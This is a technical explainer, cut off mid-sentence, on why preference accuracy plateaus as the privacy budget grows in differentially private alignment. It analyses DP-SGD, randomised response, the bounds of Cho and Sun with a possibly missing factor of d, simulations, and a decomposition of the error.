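# Why preference accuracy stops improving as the privacy budget grows in private alignment

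## Background: private preference learning and the accuracy curve

Private alignment means training a language model on human preferences under a formal limit on what the result can reveal about any one record in the data. The usual limit is differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee whose strength depends on a number called the privacy budget, or epsilon (ε). A larger budget gives weaker privacy but requires less random noise in training. Noise makes preferences harder to learn, so accuracy improves at first as the budget grows, but in several studies it soon levels off. In *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, Cho and Sun (2026) quadrupled the budget and gained less than one percentage point. They attributed the plateau to the limited set of preferences their model could express.

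### Preference records

A preference record consists of a prompt, two candidate responses and a choice between them. In a summarisation dataset that OpenAI collected, the prompt is a public Reddit post, a language model wrote the summaries, and an annotator picked the better one. Records from people using a chatbot for their own purposes can be far more personal. Cho and Sun give the example of a prompt from a 35-year-old software engineer in the Bay Area who has early-onset Parkinson's disease and asks about switching drugs. The prompt contains no name, but the details together might identify the writer.

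Companies keep records of this kind. When a Claude user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years and may train models on it. The company first separates the feedback from the user's ID, but this does not remove details that the user typed into the conversation.

A person's choice between answers can be sensitive even if the text is public. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* that someone's preferences between answers to politically charged questions can expose their beliefs or group membership.

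There is also evidence that this kind of training data leaks. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) reports that models readily reproduce examples from later stages of training, including reinforcement learning. In *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024) studied membership inference, in which an attacker tries to work out whether a particular record was in the training set. They found that models trained directly on preference pairs were easier to attack than models trained through a separate reward model.

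### From choices to rewards

To learn from choices, researchers usually assume that each response has a hidden score, its reward, and that people tend to choose the response with the higher one. Write x for the prompt, a⁺ for the preferred response, a⁻ for the rejected one and r for the reward. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives the probability of the choice as

P(a⁺ preferred to a⁻, given x) = σ( r(x, a⁺) − r(x, a⁻) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

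Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins about 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 2 wins about 88%. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change them. People's choices are also somewhat random in the model, so a response with a slightly higher reward often loses.

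A reward model is a function r_θ with adjustable parameters θ. Training looks for the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable, which means maximising the log-likelihood

Σ log σ( r_θ(x, a⁺) − r_θ(x, a⁻) )

over all the records. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit such a reward model and then train the language model to produce responses that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It uses the language model's own probabilities as an implicit reward, β log[ π(a | x) / π₀(a | x) ], where π is the model in training, π₀ is a fixed copy of the starting model and β controls the penalty for drift. Putting that reward into the same likelihood gives a loss that trains the language model directly on the pairs.

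### Differential privacy

Take two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record. A randomised training algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

P[ M(D) ∈ S ] ≤ e^ε · P[ M(D′) ∈ S ] + δ.

If δ is zero, no outcome can be more than e^ε times as likely with one version of the record as with the other. So an attacker who sees the trained model cannot learn much about that record, even if they know the rest of the data.

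The privacy budget ε limits how far an attacker's belief can move. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) gives exact limits. If the attacker initially believes with probability p that someone is in the dataset, that belief can rise to at most p / (p + (1 − p)e^−ε). The budget also limits the share of true members that an attacker's test can catch at a given false alarm rate, and Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026) give the formula in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*. The table applies both formulas to four common budgets, with δ at zero.

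| ε | e^ε | A belief of 50% can rise to | A belief of 10% can rise to | Members caught at a 5% false-alarm rate, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 62% | 15% | 8.2% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73% | 23% | 13.6% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 88% | 45% | 36.9% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 99.7% | 99.97% |

At a 5% false-alarm rate, random guessing would identify 5% of members, and a budget of 0.5 limits an attacker to only slightly more than that. A budget of 8, taken at face value, places almost no limit on the attacker.

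The face value of ε can mislead when δ is above zero. Most private training uses Gaussian noise, which cannot meet the definition with δ = 0 at any finite ε, because the ratio of the two probabilities grows without limit far out in the tails. The small allowance δ covers those rare events; Cho and Sun set it to 10⁻⁵. A single (ε, δ) pair only summarises the protection, and often understates it. Terada and colleagues reanalysed the 2020 US Census, whose published ε of 19.61 looks like no protection at all. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the underlying guarantee is as strict as an ε of 2.94 with δ = 0. Their formulas show a similar gap at the budgets in the table. At the same false-alarm rate, a single release with just enough Gaussian noise to satisfy ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵ lets an attacker catch about 51% of members, compared with the 99.97% that ε = 8 allows when δ = 0.

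Two properties make the definition practical. The first, post-processing, means that no use of a private output can weaken the guarantee unless it also uses the original data. Cho and Sun rely on this to train only the reward model privately, then use it to pick the best of several responses from a public language model without using more of the privacy budget.

The other is composition, which means that privacy losses add up. If two algorithms with independent randomness each satisfy ε, the probability of seeing a particular pair of outputs is the product of two probabilities, each of which can change by a factor of at most e^ε. Releasing both therefore satisfies 2ε. Gaussian noise allows tighter accounting, in which the loss over many equal steps grows roughly with the square root of their number. Splitting the data avoids the addition. *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement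 Learning* (Wu, Inan and colleagues, 2023) uses a separate set of people for each of the three stages of RLHF, so the privacy loss of the whole pipeline is no greater than that of one stage, but each stage learns from less data.

### Tuple-level and label privacy

The definition depends on what it means for two datasets to "differ in one record". Under tuple-level privacy, the prompt, both responses and the choice may all change, while label privacy allows only the choice to change and treats the text as public.

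Whether to protect the whole tuple or only the label depends on where the data came from. Jiang and colleagues argue that prompts in common alignment datasets are mostly public and that models wrote the responses, so protecting the text adds noise for no benefit. That is reasonable for the Reddit summaries but not for the Parkinson's prompt. Cho and Sun adopt tuple-level privacy because they want to protect the user who wrote the prompt rather than the annotator who judged the answers.

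The same ε therefore means different things under the two definitions. An algorithm that publishes every prompt and response in full but ignores the choices satisfies label privacy with ε = 0, the strongest possible value, yet has no tuple-level privacy. Tuple-level privacy does imply label privacy at the same ε, because changing only the choice is one of the changes it already covers. Label privacy is the weaker guarantee and is usually easier to achieve, because it has to hide only the one-bit choice and not the text as well. A study that reports 60% accuracy at ε = 1 under tuple-level privacy has therefore achieved a harder result than one that reports the same accuracy at the same ε under label privacy.

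The ε needed for a given accuracy also depends on the number of possible answers. Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, considers a survey in which people randomise their answers before submitting them. For respondents to give their true answer 75% of the time, ε must be about 1.1 for a yes-or-no question and about 9.3 for a question with 3,790 possible answers, the number of available emoji.

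Studies also differ in whether the developer is trusted with the raw data. In the central model, the developer sees the raw records and must ensure that the trained model does not reveal them. In the local model, each person randomises their own data before sharing it, so the developer never sees the original. *SquareχPO* (2025) covers both, with local protection for the choice alone and central protection for the whole record.

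### Adding noise to gradients or to labels

The standard method for tuple-level privacy is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. Ordinary training takes a small batch of records, computes each record's gradient (the direction to move the parameters to fit that record better or worse), and steps along the average. DP-SGD clips each record's gradient to a maximum length C before averaging, then adds Gaussian noise, scaled to C, to the average.

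Suppose the model has two parameters, the batch has two records, and C = 1. The first record's gradient, (3, 4), has length 5, so clipping shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8). The second record's gradient, (0.3, −0.4), has length 0.5, so it stays as it is. The average of the two is (0.45, 0.2). The algorithm then adds random noise, say (−0.1, 0.3), to get (0.35, 0.5), and moves the parameters a small distance in the opposite direction. Because no clipped gradient is longer than C, swapping one record for another can shift the average of a batch of size B by at most 2C/B, and the noise has to be large enough to hide a shift of that size.

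Clipping can change the direction of the average gradient. In the example, the average would have been (1.65, 1.8) without clipping, with the second coordinate slightly larger than the first; after clipping, the second is less than half the first. Noise has a mean of zero and tends to cancel out over many steps, but this distortion does not. Raising ε without changing C does not reduce the distortion, so an accuracy curve can flatten below the non-private level even when almost no noise remains.

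The noise also goes into every trained parameter. Jiang and colleagues show that the typical length of the whole noise vector grows with the square root of the number of trained parameters, which is one reason to train few of them.

Label privacy allows a simpler method called randomised response, which flips each choice with a fixed probability before training begins. The technique comes from surveys on sensitive subjects. In *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail*, the privacy blogger Ted explains it with a question about illegal drugs. Each respondent tosses a coin and answers truthfully on heads. On tails, a second toss decides the answer. A drug user then says yes 75% of the time and a non-user 25% of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is log 3, or about 1.1.

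*Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) states the general rule for a preference with two possible values: keep the true choice with probability e^ε / (e^ε + 1) and flip it with probability 1 / (e^ε + 1). The ratio between those probabilities is e^ε, as the definition requires. At ε = 1, the algorithm draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each record and swaps the two responses if the number is below 0.269. The developer can then train as usual for any length of time, because everything after the flip is post-processing.

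Under randomised response, the share of flipped choices drops quickly as the privacy budget grows, from 38% at ε = 0.5 to 27% at ε = 1, 12% at ε = 2 and 0.03% at ε = 8. So few choices are flipped at ε = 8 that the accuracy curve has to be nearly flat by then, whatever model is used. Flips also weaken the signal without reversing it. If 80% of people prefer one response, about 64% of the randomised choices still favour it at ε = 1.

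Other mechanisms can handle answers with more than two options. *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (2026) compares randomised response and DP-SGD with the exponential mechanism, which picks a label at random, with higher probability for labels that more respondents chose.

### A linear head on a frozen model

A common way to build a reward model is to take a pretrained language model, freeze its weights, and train only a small part on top. The frozen model turns each prompt and response into a list of d numbers, the fixed representation φ(x, a). The trained part, a linear head, takes a weighted sum of them:

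r(x, a) = ⟨φ(x, a), θ⟩.

Training adjusts only the d weights in θ. If the frozen model gives two responses the same representation, the head gives them the same reward, regardless of the amount of training data or the size of the privacy budget.

This arrangement suits DP-SGD because nobody has to guess how long the gradients might be. The loss for one pair is −log σ(⟨φ(x, a⁺) − φ(x, a⁻), θ⟩), and its gradient is

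−(1 − σ(⟨φ(x, a⁺) − φ(x, a⁻), θ⟩)) · (φ(x, a⁺) − φ(x, a⁻)).

The factor in front has a size between 0 and 1. If every representation has length at most L, the difference between two of them has length at most 2L, and so does the gradient. Cho and Sun note that a final normalisation step can enforce this limit. With C = 2L, clipping never changes the gradient, so privacy affects training only through the added noise.

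Training the language model itself, as DPO does, offers no such guarantee. The DPO gradient contains the term ∇ log π(a | x) = ∇π(a | x) / π(a | x), whose denominator can be arbitrarily close to zero. The ratio does not always become large, because the numerator may shrink too, but for a deep network there is generally no limit that one can calculate in advance. A response's log-probability is also a sum over all its tokens, so long responses can produce large gradients. DP-SGD therefore has to clip the gradients, which causes the distortion described above.

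### Measuring accuracy

Preference accuracy is the share of held-out pairs (pairs not used in training) in which the model scores the preferred response higher than the rejected one. Random guessing gets 50%. A model can't reach 100% if people disagree about which response is better. When 60% of people prefer one response and 40% the other, even a model with the true rewards is right about that pair only 60% of the time.

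The score used to rank responses differs from study to study. A reward model outputs a score directly. Jiang and colleagues use DPO's implicit reward, which compares the trained model's probability with that of the starting model. For models without an explicit reward, Cho and Sun use the plain log-probability of each response, which can rank the same pair differently from the implicit reward. Reported accuracies are also less precise than their decimal places suggest, since an accuracy near 60% on 8,000 test pairs has a standard error of about half a percentage point.

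Preference accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher reward, not on the size of the gap. Doubling every weight in a linear head, for example, doubles all the rewards but leaves accuracy unchanged. Privacy noise lowers accuracy only when it puts a pair in the wrong order, so once the noise is small compared with most of the gaps between rewards, reducing it further changes few results. If accuracy flattens as the privacy budget ε grows, extra budget has stopped helping, but the curve does not show why. The remaining mistakes could come from limits on what the model can represent, too few preference pairs, disagreement among annotators, poor optimisation, or clipping that stays the same as the budget grows.

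## Theory and simulation when the model class contains the true reward

Even when a linear head can represent the true reward exactly, its performance levels off as the privacy budget grows, because a finite number of preference pairs leaves some error that no budget can remove. Cho and Sun's theory covers this case by assuming realizability, which means that the true reward is a weighted sum of the frozen model's features. They prove how fast the remaining error shrinks with more data and a larger budget. Their theorem predicts a plateau without any capacity limit, although they attributed the plateau in their language-model experiment to limited capacity.

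### The gap that the theorem bounds

The theorem is about the quality of the final policy, the rule that gives each response a probability π(a | x). Cho and Sun define a policy's value as its average true reward minus a penalty for moving away from the public starting model π₀:

V(π) = E[ r*(x, a) ] − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here r* is the true reward, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The parameter η is the inverse of the β in DPO, so a larger η allows the policy to move further from π₀. For any reward function r, the policy with the highest value is proportional to π₀(a | x) · exp(η r(x, a)). Cho and Sun train a private reward model and substitute it for r in this formula. The suboptimality gap is the value of the policy built from the true reward minus the value of the policy built from the private reward model.

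For example, a prompt might have two equally good responses that π₀ produces equally often. With η = 1, if the learned reward wrongly scores one response 0.4 higher than the other, the policy produces that response 60% of the time and the gap is 0.020. Halving the reward error to 0.2 cuts the gap to a quarter of that, 0.005.

### Four assumptions

The first assumption is that prompts are independent draws from one distribution, π₀ generates both responses independently, and annotators choose between them with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry model, so annotators can disagree.

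The second is realizability, which means that some weight vector θ* gives the true reward r*(x, a) = ⟨φ(x, a), θ*⟩ for every prompt x and response a. θ* has length at most R, and every feature vector φ(x, a) has length at most L.

The third is that the features vary in every direction. Cho and Sun require λ, the smallest eigenvalue of the d × d matrix E[Δφ Δφᵀ], to be above zero, where Δφ is the difference between the feature vectors of two responses to the same prompt. This eigenvalue is the mean squared size of these differences in the direction where they vary least. If it were zero, two different weight vectors could predict the same choices, and no amount of data could distinguish them.

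The fourth assumption, called coverage, is that no policy under consideration makes any response more than C times as likely as π₀ does. For policies of the form above, this follows from the second assumption, with C at most e^(2ηRL). When η is 1, this bound is about 7.4 for RL = 1 and about 403 for RL = 3.

Under these assumptions, if n ≥ (32L²/λ) · log(d/ρ), then with probability at least 1 − ρ the gap is at most of order

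ηd/n + ηd/(n²ε²).

The first term is sampling error and the second is privacy error. The statement leaves out logarithms and treats λ, L, R and C as constants.

### How the proof works

The proof begins with the shape of the training loss. For one preference pair, the matrix of second derivatives is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) · Δφ Δφᵀ, where z is the difference between the two predicted rewards. The factor in front is 0.25 when z is 0, about 0.105 when z is 2 and about 0.018 when z is 4. Since z can't exceed 2RL in size, the factor never falls below its value there. With enough pairs, the average of Δφ Δφᵀ over the training data also comes close to its expected value, and its smallest eigenvalue is at least λ/2 with high probability. This is where the condition on n comes from. Together, these facts show that the loss is strongly convex: it curves upwards in every direction, with curvature of at least

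μ = (λ/2) · σ(2RL)(1 − σ(2RL)).

The next step bounds the damage from the noise in DP-SGD. Cho and Sun take this bound from Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*. Suppose the algorithm takes T steps and uses one randomly chosen pair at each. To stay within the budget over all T steps, it must add noise with a variance of about L²T/(n²ε²) to each of the d coordinates. On a strongly convex loss, the excess over the lowest possible training loss is then about the squared size of a noisy gradient divided by μT:

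( L² + dL²T/(n²ε²) ) / (μT) = L²/(μT) + dL²/(μn²ε²).

More steps shrink the first term but leave the second unchanged, because each extra step also raises the noise required at every step. Bassily and colleagues make the first term negligible by setting T = n², which is about a billion steps for 32,000 pairs. Cho and Sun note that without strong convexity, the error due to privacy would typically fall only as 1/n instead of 1/n².

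The bound of Bassily and colleagues averages over the noise for a fixed dataset, but Cho and Sun need a guarantee that also covers the random draw of the data. To get it, they show that, with high probability, no noise vector exceeds a certain length, and then analyse a version of the algorithm whose noise never exceeds that length.

Under strong convexity, a small excess loss also implies a small error in the weights. If the private weights are θ̃ and the best non-private fit is θ̂, the excess loss is at least (μ/2)‖θ̃ − θ̂‖², so the squared distance between θ̃ and θ̂ is at most about dL²/(μ²n²ε²). The squared distance between θ̂ and the true weights is of order d/n.

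The last step uses the error in the weights to bound the loss in policy value. Cho and Sun gradually change the true reward into the learned one and track the value of the resulting policy. The policy is optimal at the start, so a small change in the reward does not lower its value to first order. The total loss is at most η times the squared reward error, averaged over the responses of some policy along the path. Under the coverage assumption, the average can be taken over the responses of π₀ instead if the bound is multiplied by C. Each squared reward error is at most L²‖θ̃ − θ*‖², so adding the two distances gives the theorem.

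### What a larger budget removes

For a fixed dataset, the bound has the form A + B/ε², where A is of order ηd/n and B/ε² is the privacy error. Doubling ε cuts the privacy error to a quarter, so raising ε from 0.5 to 1 removes 75% of it, and raising ε from 0.5 to 2 removes 94%. Larger values of ε remove little more, and the bound flattens at A.

The remaining error is sampling error, which depends on the number of pairs n and the number of features d but not on ε. Cho and Sun cite an earlier result showing that even non-private methods face a worst-case gap of order d/n, so no algorithm can avoid this error, though doubling the number of pairs halves it.

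Capacity error does not appear in the bound because realizability sets it to zero. Cho and Sun's theorem therefore can't support their explanation that a capacity ceiling caused the plateau in their experiment. It gives a competing explanation, that the curve flattens because the dataset is finite. More data would distinguish the two, because it would raise a plateau caused by sampling error but not one caused by limited capacity.

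The theorem is about value, while the experiments with language models report preference accuracy. These measures may stop improving at different privacy budgets, because a reward error can reduce value even if it leaves every pair in the right order.

### The lower bound and its three regimes

An upper bound shows that one algorithm does at least this well. To find out whether another private algorithm could do better, Cho and Sun also prove a lower bound. For ε ≤ 1, δ ≤ ε and n at least a constant times d, every private algorithm has a worst-case gap of at least a constant times

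max{ d/n, min( 1/(nε), d/(n²ε²) ) }.

The proof uses two situations that are hard to tell apart. In both, there are d equally common prompts, each with two possible responses, and the responses are equally good at all but one prompt. At that prompt, one response is better by an amount c, and the situations differ only in which response is better. Only about n/d of the records involve that prompt. Because choices are partly random, changing about (n/d) · tanh(c/2) records turns a dataset from the first situation into one from the second, on average. A private algorithm's output can barely change when fewer than about 1/ε records change, so if c is around d/(nε), the algorithm will often favour the wrong response. The loss from this mistake is about c² at a prompt that comes up 1/d of the time, which gives an average loss of about d/(n²ε²). When c is large, the loss grows in proportion to c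 instead, which gives 1/(nε).

Cho and Sun divide the result into three regimes.

| Number of pairs | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| n above 1/ε² | d/n | d/n |
| n between d/ε and 1/ε² | d/(n²ε²) | d/(n²ε²) |
| n below d/ε | 1/(nε) | d/(n²ε²) |

Sampling error dominates in the first regime, and privacy error dominates in the second. The bounds match in both, up to constant and logarithmic factors. Cho and Sun don't claim a match in the third regime.

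The second regime is narrower than it appears in the table. It exists only if d/ε is smaller than 1/ε², which requires ε below 1/d and therefore n above d². For a model with 2,048 features, this means a budget below 0.0005 and more than 4 million preference pairs. Whenever ε is above 1/d, the privacy part of the lower bound is smaller than d/n, whatever the number of pairs. This lower bound therefore does not show that privacy increases the error at the budgets people use.

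The restriction to ε ≤ 1 comes from the statistical test behind the proof. Cho and Sun's experiments go up to ε = 2, where the privacy part of the lower bound no longer applies. The d/n part, which produces the plateau, still applies because it also holds for non-private algorithms.

The two bounds also rest on different conditions. In the lower bound's example, the features vary in only one direction, so λ is zero and the upper bound's third assumption fails. Giving each of the other prompts its own feature, with a true weight of zero, fixes this, and the lower bound's argument still holds. If π₀ chooses both responses equally often, λ becomes 1/(2d), which is above zero but shrinks as the number of features grows.

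### A hidden factor of d

The same thing happens with any features of bounded length. The eigenvalues of E[Δφ Δφᵀ] add up to the mean squared length of Δφ. Since Δφ has length at most 2L, the sum is at most 4L². The smallest of d eigenvalues can't exceed their average, so

λ ≤ 4L²/d.

*Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan, 2023) states the same relationship, up to a constant, for its own version of λ. Cho and Sun's first assumption makes the limit on λ slightly stricter. If both responses are independent draws from π₀, the mean squared length of their difference is at most 2L², so λ is at most 2L²/d.

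Cho and Sun treat λ as a constant, and their final rates leave it out. If λ stays in the calculation, the ratio of privacy error to sampling error is proportional to L²/(λnε²), whereas the published rates imply 1/(nε²). Even when λ is as large as the features allow, L²/λ is proportional to d. The ratio is then about d/(nε²), and the two errors are equal at

ε ≈ √(d/n), instead of ε ≈ 1/√n.

Cho and Sun conclude that privacy does not worsen the dependence on the number of features, d. That would be true if λ stayed fixed as d grew, but it can't when features have bounded length. Allowing longer features doesn't help either, because L² is in the numerator.

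Other work supports the extra factor. Chowdhury and colleagues study the same linear reward and the same Bradley–Terry choices under label privacy. For a trusted developer and δ = 0, they prove that the squared error of any private estimator is at least of order

d/n + d²/(n²ε²).

They measure error by how far the predicted reward differences are from the true ones on the training pairs, not by the distance between weight vectors. The sampling term matches Cho and Sun's, but the privacy term is larger by a factor of d. The missing λ can account for this difference, which would otherwise be surprising because tuple-level privacy is the stronger guarantee and should add at least as much error.

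Another possible explanation is that the lower bound requires δ = 0, and in problems with many dimensions that stricter guarantee can itself increase the error. For δ above zero, Chowdhury and colleagues have a weaker lower bound on the squared distance between weight vectors, with a privacy term of d/(n²(ε + δ)²). They leave open a gap of order d between that bound and what their algorithm achieves.

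A linear head trained on Bradley–Terry choices is a logistic regression on feature differences, which makes it a generalised linear model. For these models under tuple-level privacy with δ above zero, *The Cost of Privacy in Generalized Linear Models* (Cai, Wang and Zhang, 2020) gives a private algorithm whose extra squared error is of order d² · log(1/δ)/(n²ε²), up to further logarithmic factors, and proves that no private algorithm can do much better. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that their own bound for δ above zero has d in place of d² because label privacy protects a single choice, while tuple-level privacy also protects a vector of d features.

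The argument for d² uses an imagined attacker, an approach that *Score Attack* (Cai, Wang and Zhang, 2023) develops into a general method. The attacker computes a record's score, which is the gradient of the record's log-likelihood at the true parameters, and checks whether the score points in the same direction as the error in the private estimate. If the record was in the training data, it pulled the estimate towards itself, so the score and the error tend to align.

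For an accurate estimator, this agreement adds up to about d over all n records, or one unit per parameter. If the parameters are scaled so that one record carries about one unit of information on each, privacy at small ε limits each record's share to roughly ε times the length of the estimation error. So nε times the length of the error must be at least about d, and the squared error must be at least about d²/(n²ε²).

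### An example with 2,048 features and 32,000 pairs

The reward model in Cho and Sun's language-model experiment has d = 2,048 features and n = 32,000 training pairs. The table gives the ratio of privacy error to sampling error for these values, first with the published rates and then with the factor d restored.

| ε | Published rates, 1/(nε²) | With the factor d, d/(nε²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 0.87 | 1,778 |
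| 0.1 | 0.003 | 6.4 |
| 0.25 | 0.0005 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.0001 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.00003 | 0.064 |
| 2 | 0.000008 | 0.016 |

According to the published rates, privacy error and sampling error cross at ε ≈ 0.006, so privacy noise is irrelevant at any budget a developer would consider. Restoring the factor d moves the crossover to about 0.25. Privacy error is then still about a quarter of the sampling error at ε = 0.5, and the total error falls by 19% between ε = 0.5 and ε = 2. The curve would look nearly flat from ε = 1 onwards, even without a capacity limit.

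These figures leave out large constants and logarithms. The bound that Cho and Sun take from Bassily and colleagues multiplies the privacy term by log²(n/δ) · log(1/δ), which is about 5,500 for 32,000 pairs and δ = 10⁻⁵. Taken literally, the bound raises the crossover by a factor of 74, from 0.25 to about 19. The true factor is probably much smaller, because newer methods of tracking privacy loss allow less noise for the same budget. Still, the theory alone isn't enough to establish whether budgets between 0.5 and 2 lie on the flat part of the curve.

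The limit on λ also affects the theorem's condition on the number of pairs. Substituting λ ≤ 4L²/d into n ≥ (32L²/λ) · log(d/ρ) gives

n ≥ 8d · log(d/ρ).

With 2,048 features and a 5% chance of failure (ρ = 0.05), the requirement is 16,384 × 10.62, or about 174,000 pairs, more than five times the number in the experiment. The stricter limit, λ ≤ 2L²/d, doubles the requirement to about 348,000. Both figures assume that the features vary equally in all directions. Any unevenness makes λ smaller and the requirement larger. Even with the more lenient limit, 32,000 pairs would be enough for at most 440 features.

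The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for the language-model experiment. Training could still succeed there, because the condition is only sufficient, and a linear head may learn well with far fewer pairs.

### Simulations with a known reward

Cho and Sun also tested their theory on artificial data, where they knew the true reward and could compute the gap directly. They used between 3 and 9 features. Each prompt was a short list of random numbers between −1 and 1. The features were these numbers and their squares, shifted to average zero, with signs that depended on the response. The true weights alternated between 1/√d and −1/√d. Cho and Sun set the clipping threshold to 2L, which kept clipping inactive, and averaged every result over 30 trials.

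In the first set of simulations, with five features, a larger ε gave a smaller gap at every sample size. The curves for different budgets came together as the number of pairs, n, grew. The theorem predicts this because privacy error falls as 1/n² and sampling error only as 1/n. At a fixed budget of ε = 1, more features led to a larger gap.

Cho and Sun give more exact figures for seven features. With η = 1 and 1,000 pairs, the gap was about 0.043 at ε = 1 and 0.020 at ε = 2. At ε = 1 the private policy's value was 0.064 above the starting model's. Adding the gap of 0.043 puts the largest possible improvement at about 0.107. The private policy achieved roughly 60% of that improvement at ε = 1 and 81% at ε = 2.

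Doubling the budget cut the gap roughly in half. Privacy error alone would have fallen to a quarter, so part of the gap must have had another source. If the gap has the form A + B/ε², the two figures imply that A is about 0.012 and B about 0.031, which would make privacy error and sampling error equal at ε ≈ 1.6. The published rates give a crossover of 0.03 for 1,000 pairs, and √(d/n) gives 0.08. Two measurements can determine A and B but can't test the formula. Still, the difference between 1.6 and these predictions suggests that the missing constants and logarithms matter in practice. If √(d/n) were too low by the same factor for 2,048 features and 32,000 pairs, the crossover there would be near ε = 5. This extrapolation is very rough because the constants also depend on the features and the training procedure.

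The effect of η fits the theory reasonably well. The upper bound is proportional to η. At ε = 1 and 1,000 pairs, the gap was 0.024 for η = 0.5, 0.043 for η = 1 and 0.070 for η = 2, so it grew by a factor of 1.8 with the first doubling of η and 1.6 with the second.

The effect of sample size matches the theory less closely. With ε = 1 and η = 1, the reported improvements over the starting model imply gaps of about 0.203 for 100 pairs, 0.072 for 500 and 0.043 for 1,000. Going from 500 to 1,000 pairs reduced the gap by 40%, while the theory predicts that sampling error falls by 50% and privacy error by 75%. The simulations confirm the direction of each effect more clearly than its rate.

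One reason may be that these datasets are too small for the theorem to apply. The squared features vary little, which keeps λ at or below 8/45. With seven features, L² is 16/3, so the theorem requires at least 4,700 pairs for a 5% chance of failure. Datasets of 1,000 pairs don't meet this requirement for any value of ρ. Even so, at η = 1, the policy obtained from the private reward model beat the starting model in all 30 trials with 1,000 pairs, though it was worse in 29 of 30 with 100 pairs.

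Cho and Sun compared their method with two that also train the policy under privacy. One applies DP-SGD to DPO. The other splits the data in half, trains a private reward model on one half and then trains the policy privately on the other. With η = 1, ε = 2 and 1,000 pairs, private DPO did about as well as their own method, with a gap of 0.022, while the split method had a gap of 0.055. With η = 0.5 and ε = 1, private DPO had a gap of 0.270, compared with 0.024 for the private reward model, and its policy was worse than the starting model in every trial. A higher clipping threshold made this worse, because the noise grows in proportion to the threshold. Private training can therefore fail badly on a problem with only a handful of features, for reasons unrelated to a frozen language model's representation.

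Chowdhury and colleagues ran simulations under label privacy, with 1,000 to 10,000 pairs and 100 repetitions. They drew the features and the true weights from a normal distribution. The error was smallest for non-private training, larger when a trusted developer added noise during training, and largest when each label was randomised before the developer saw it. All three errors fell as the number of pairs grew.

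None of these simulations could have shown a capacity ceiling, because each one generated choices from a linear reward and then fitted a linear reward to the same features. The best head in the class therefore matches the true reward, and with enough pairs the gap can shrink towards zero at any fixed budget. For a fixed number of pairs n, the gap levels off as ε grows, but it levels off at a lower value when n is larger. A capacity ceiling would leave a gap however large n and ε became. Producing one would require a head that cannot represent the true reward, such as one that uses only five of the seven features that generate it.

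## Theory when the model class is too small

A linear head has capacity error if no weighted sum of the frozen features equals the true reward.

Suppose half of all prompts call for a short answer and half for a long one. The two responses to each prompt differ only in length, always by the same amount, and 80% of annotators choose the length that suits the prompt. If length is the only feature, the head has a single weight for both kinds of prompt. The best weight is zero, and accuracy is 50%, compared with 80% for the true reward. Adding a second feature, equal to length for one kind of prompt and minus length for the other, would raise accuracy to 80%.

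### Splitting the error

Let R(r) be the average log loss of a reward function r on new pairs, which is the average of −log σ(r(x, a⁺) − r(x, a⁻)). The split compares four reward functions:

- r*, the true reward
- r̄, the best function in the model class, which training would find with unlimited data
- r̂, the function in the class that best fits the n training pairs, without privacy
- r̃, the result of private training.

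The loss of the private model is then

R(r̃) = R(r*) + [R(r̄) − R(r*)] + [R(r̂) − R(r̄)] + [R(r̃) − R(r̂)].

This equation always holds because everything on the right except R(r̃) cancels. R(r*) is the loss due to label noise, which remains even with the true reward. The three brackets are the capacity error, the sampling error and the error that private training adds. In the example about length, R(r*) is 0.500 and R(r̄) is 0.693, so the capacity error is 0.193.

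In *Locally Private Estimation with Public Features*, Ma, Jia and Yang (2025) split the error into the same three parts, which they call approximation error, sample error and privatised error. They study a different problem, in which people randomise their own data and the model predicts a number instead of a preference.

The last bracket combines noise, clipping and optimisation error, which can be separated by repeating the private training run with clipping but no noise, and then with neither. The change in loss from removing the noise is the noise error, and the further change from removing clipping is the clipping error. Any remaining difference from the loss of r̂ is optimisation error, which comes from stopping too early or using a poor learning rate. Capacity and sampling error can't be negative, because r* has the lowest loss of all functions and r̄ has the lowest in the class. The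 other three errors can be negative, because r̂ is best only on the training pairs and a run that stops early or contains a little noise may do better on new ones.

| Error | Larger ε | More pairs | Larger model class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label noise | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Capacity | No effect | No effect | Falls |
| Sampling | No effect | Falls, roughly as 1/n | Usually rises |
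| Privacy: noise | Falls, roughly as 1/ε² | Falls, roughly as 1/n² | Usually rises |
| Privacy: clipping | No effect at a fixed threshold | Little effect | Varies |
| Optimisation | Little effect | Little effect | Varies |

The noise rates apply to the central model of differential privacy with a linear head. When people randomise their own data, noise error falls only as 1/n.

The function with the lowest log loss also has the highest possible preference accuracy if the model class contains the true reward. In a class that is too small, another function may rank more pairs correctly despite a higher log loss.

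### What remains of the realizable theory

Most of Cho and Sun's proof works without realizability. The curvature of the loss depends on the features and the weights, and not on whether a linear reward produced the choices. Their bounds on sampling and privacy error therefore still hold, up to constants, if one measures the distance to the best head r̄ instead of to the true reward. As long as the true reward is bounded, the last step of the proof then gives a policy gap of at most order

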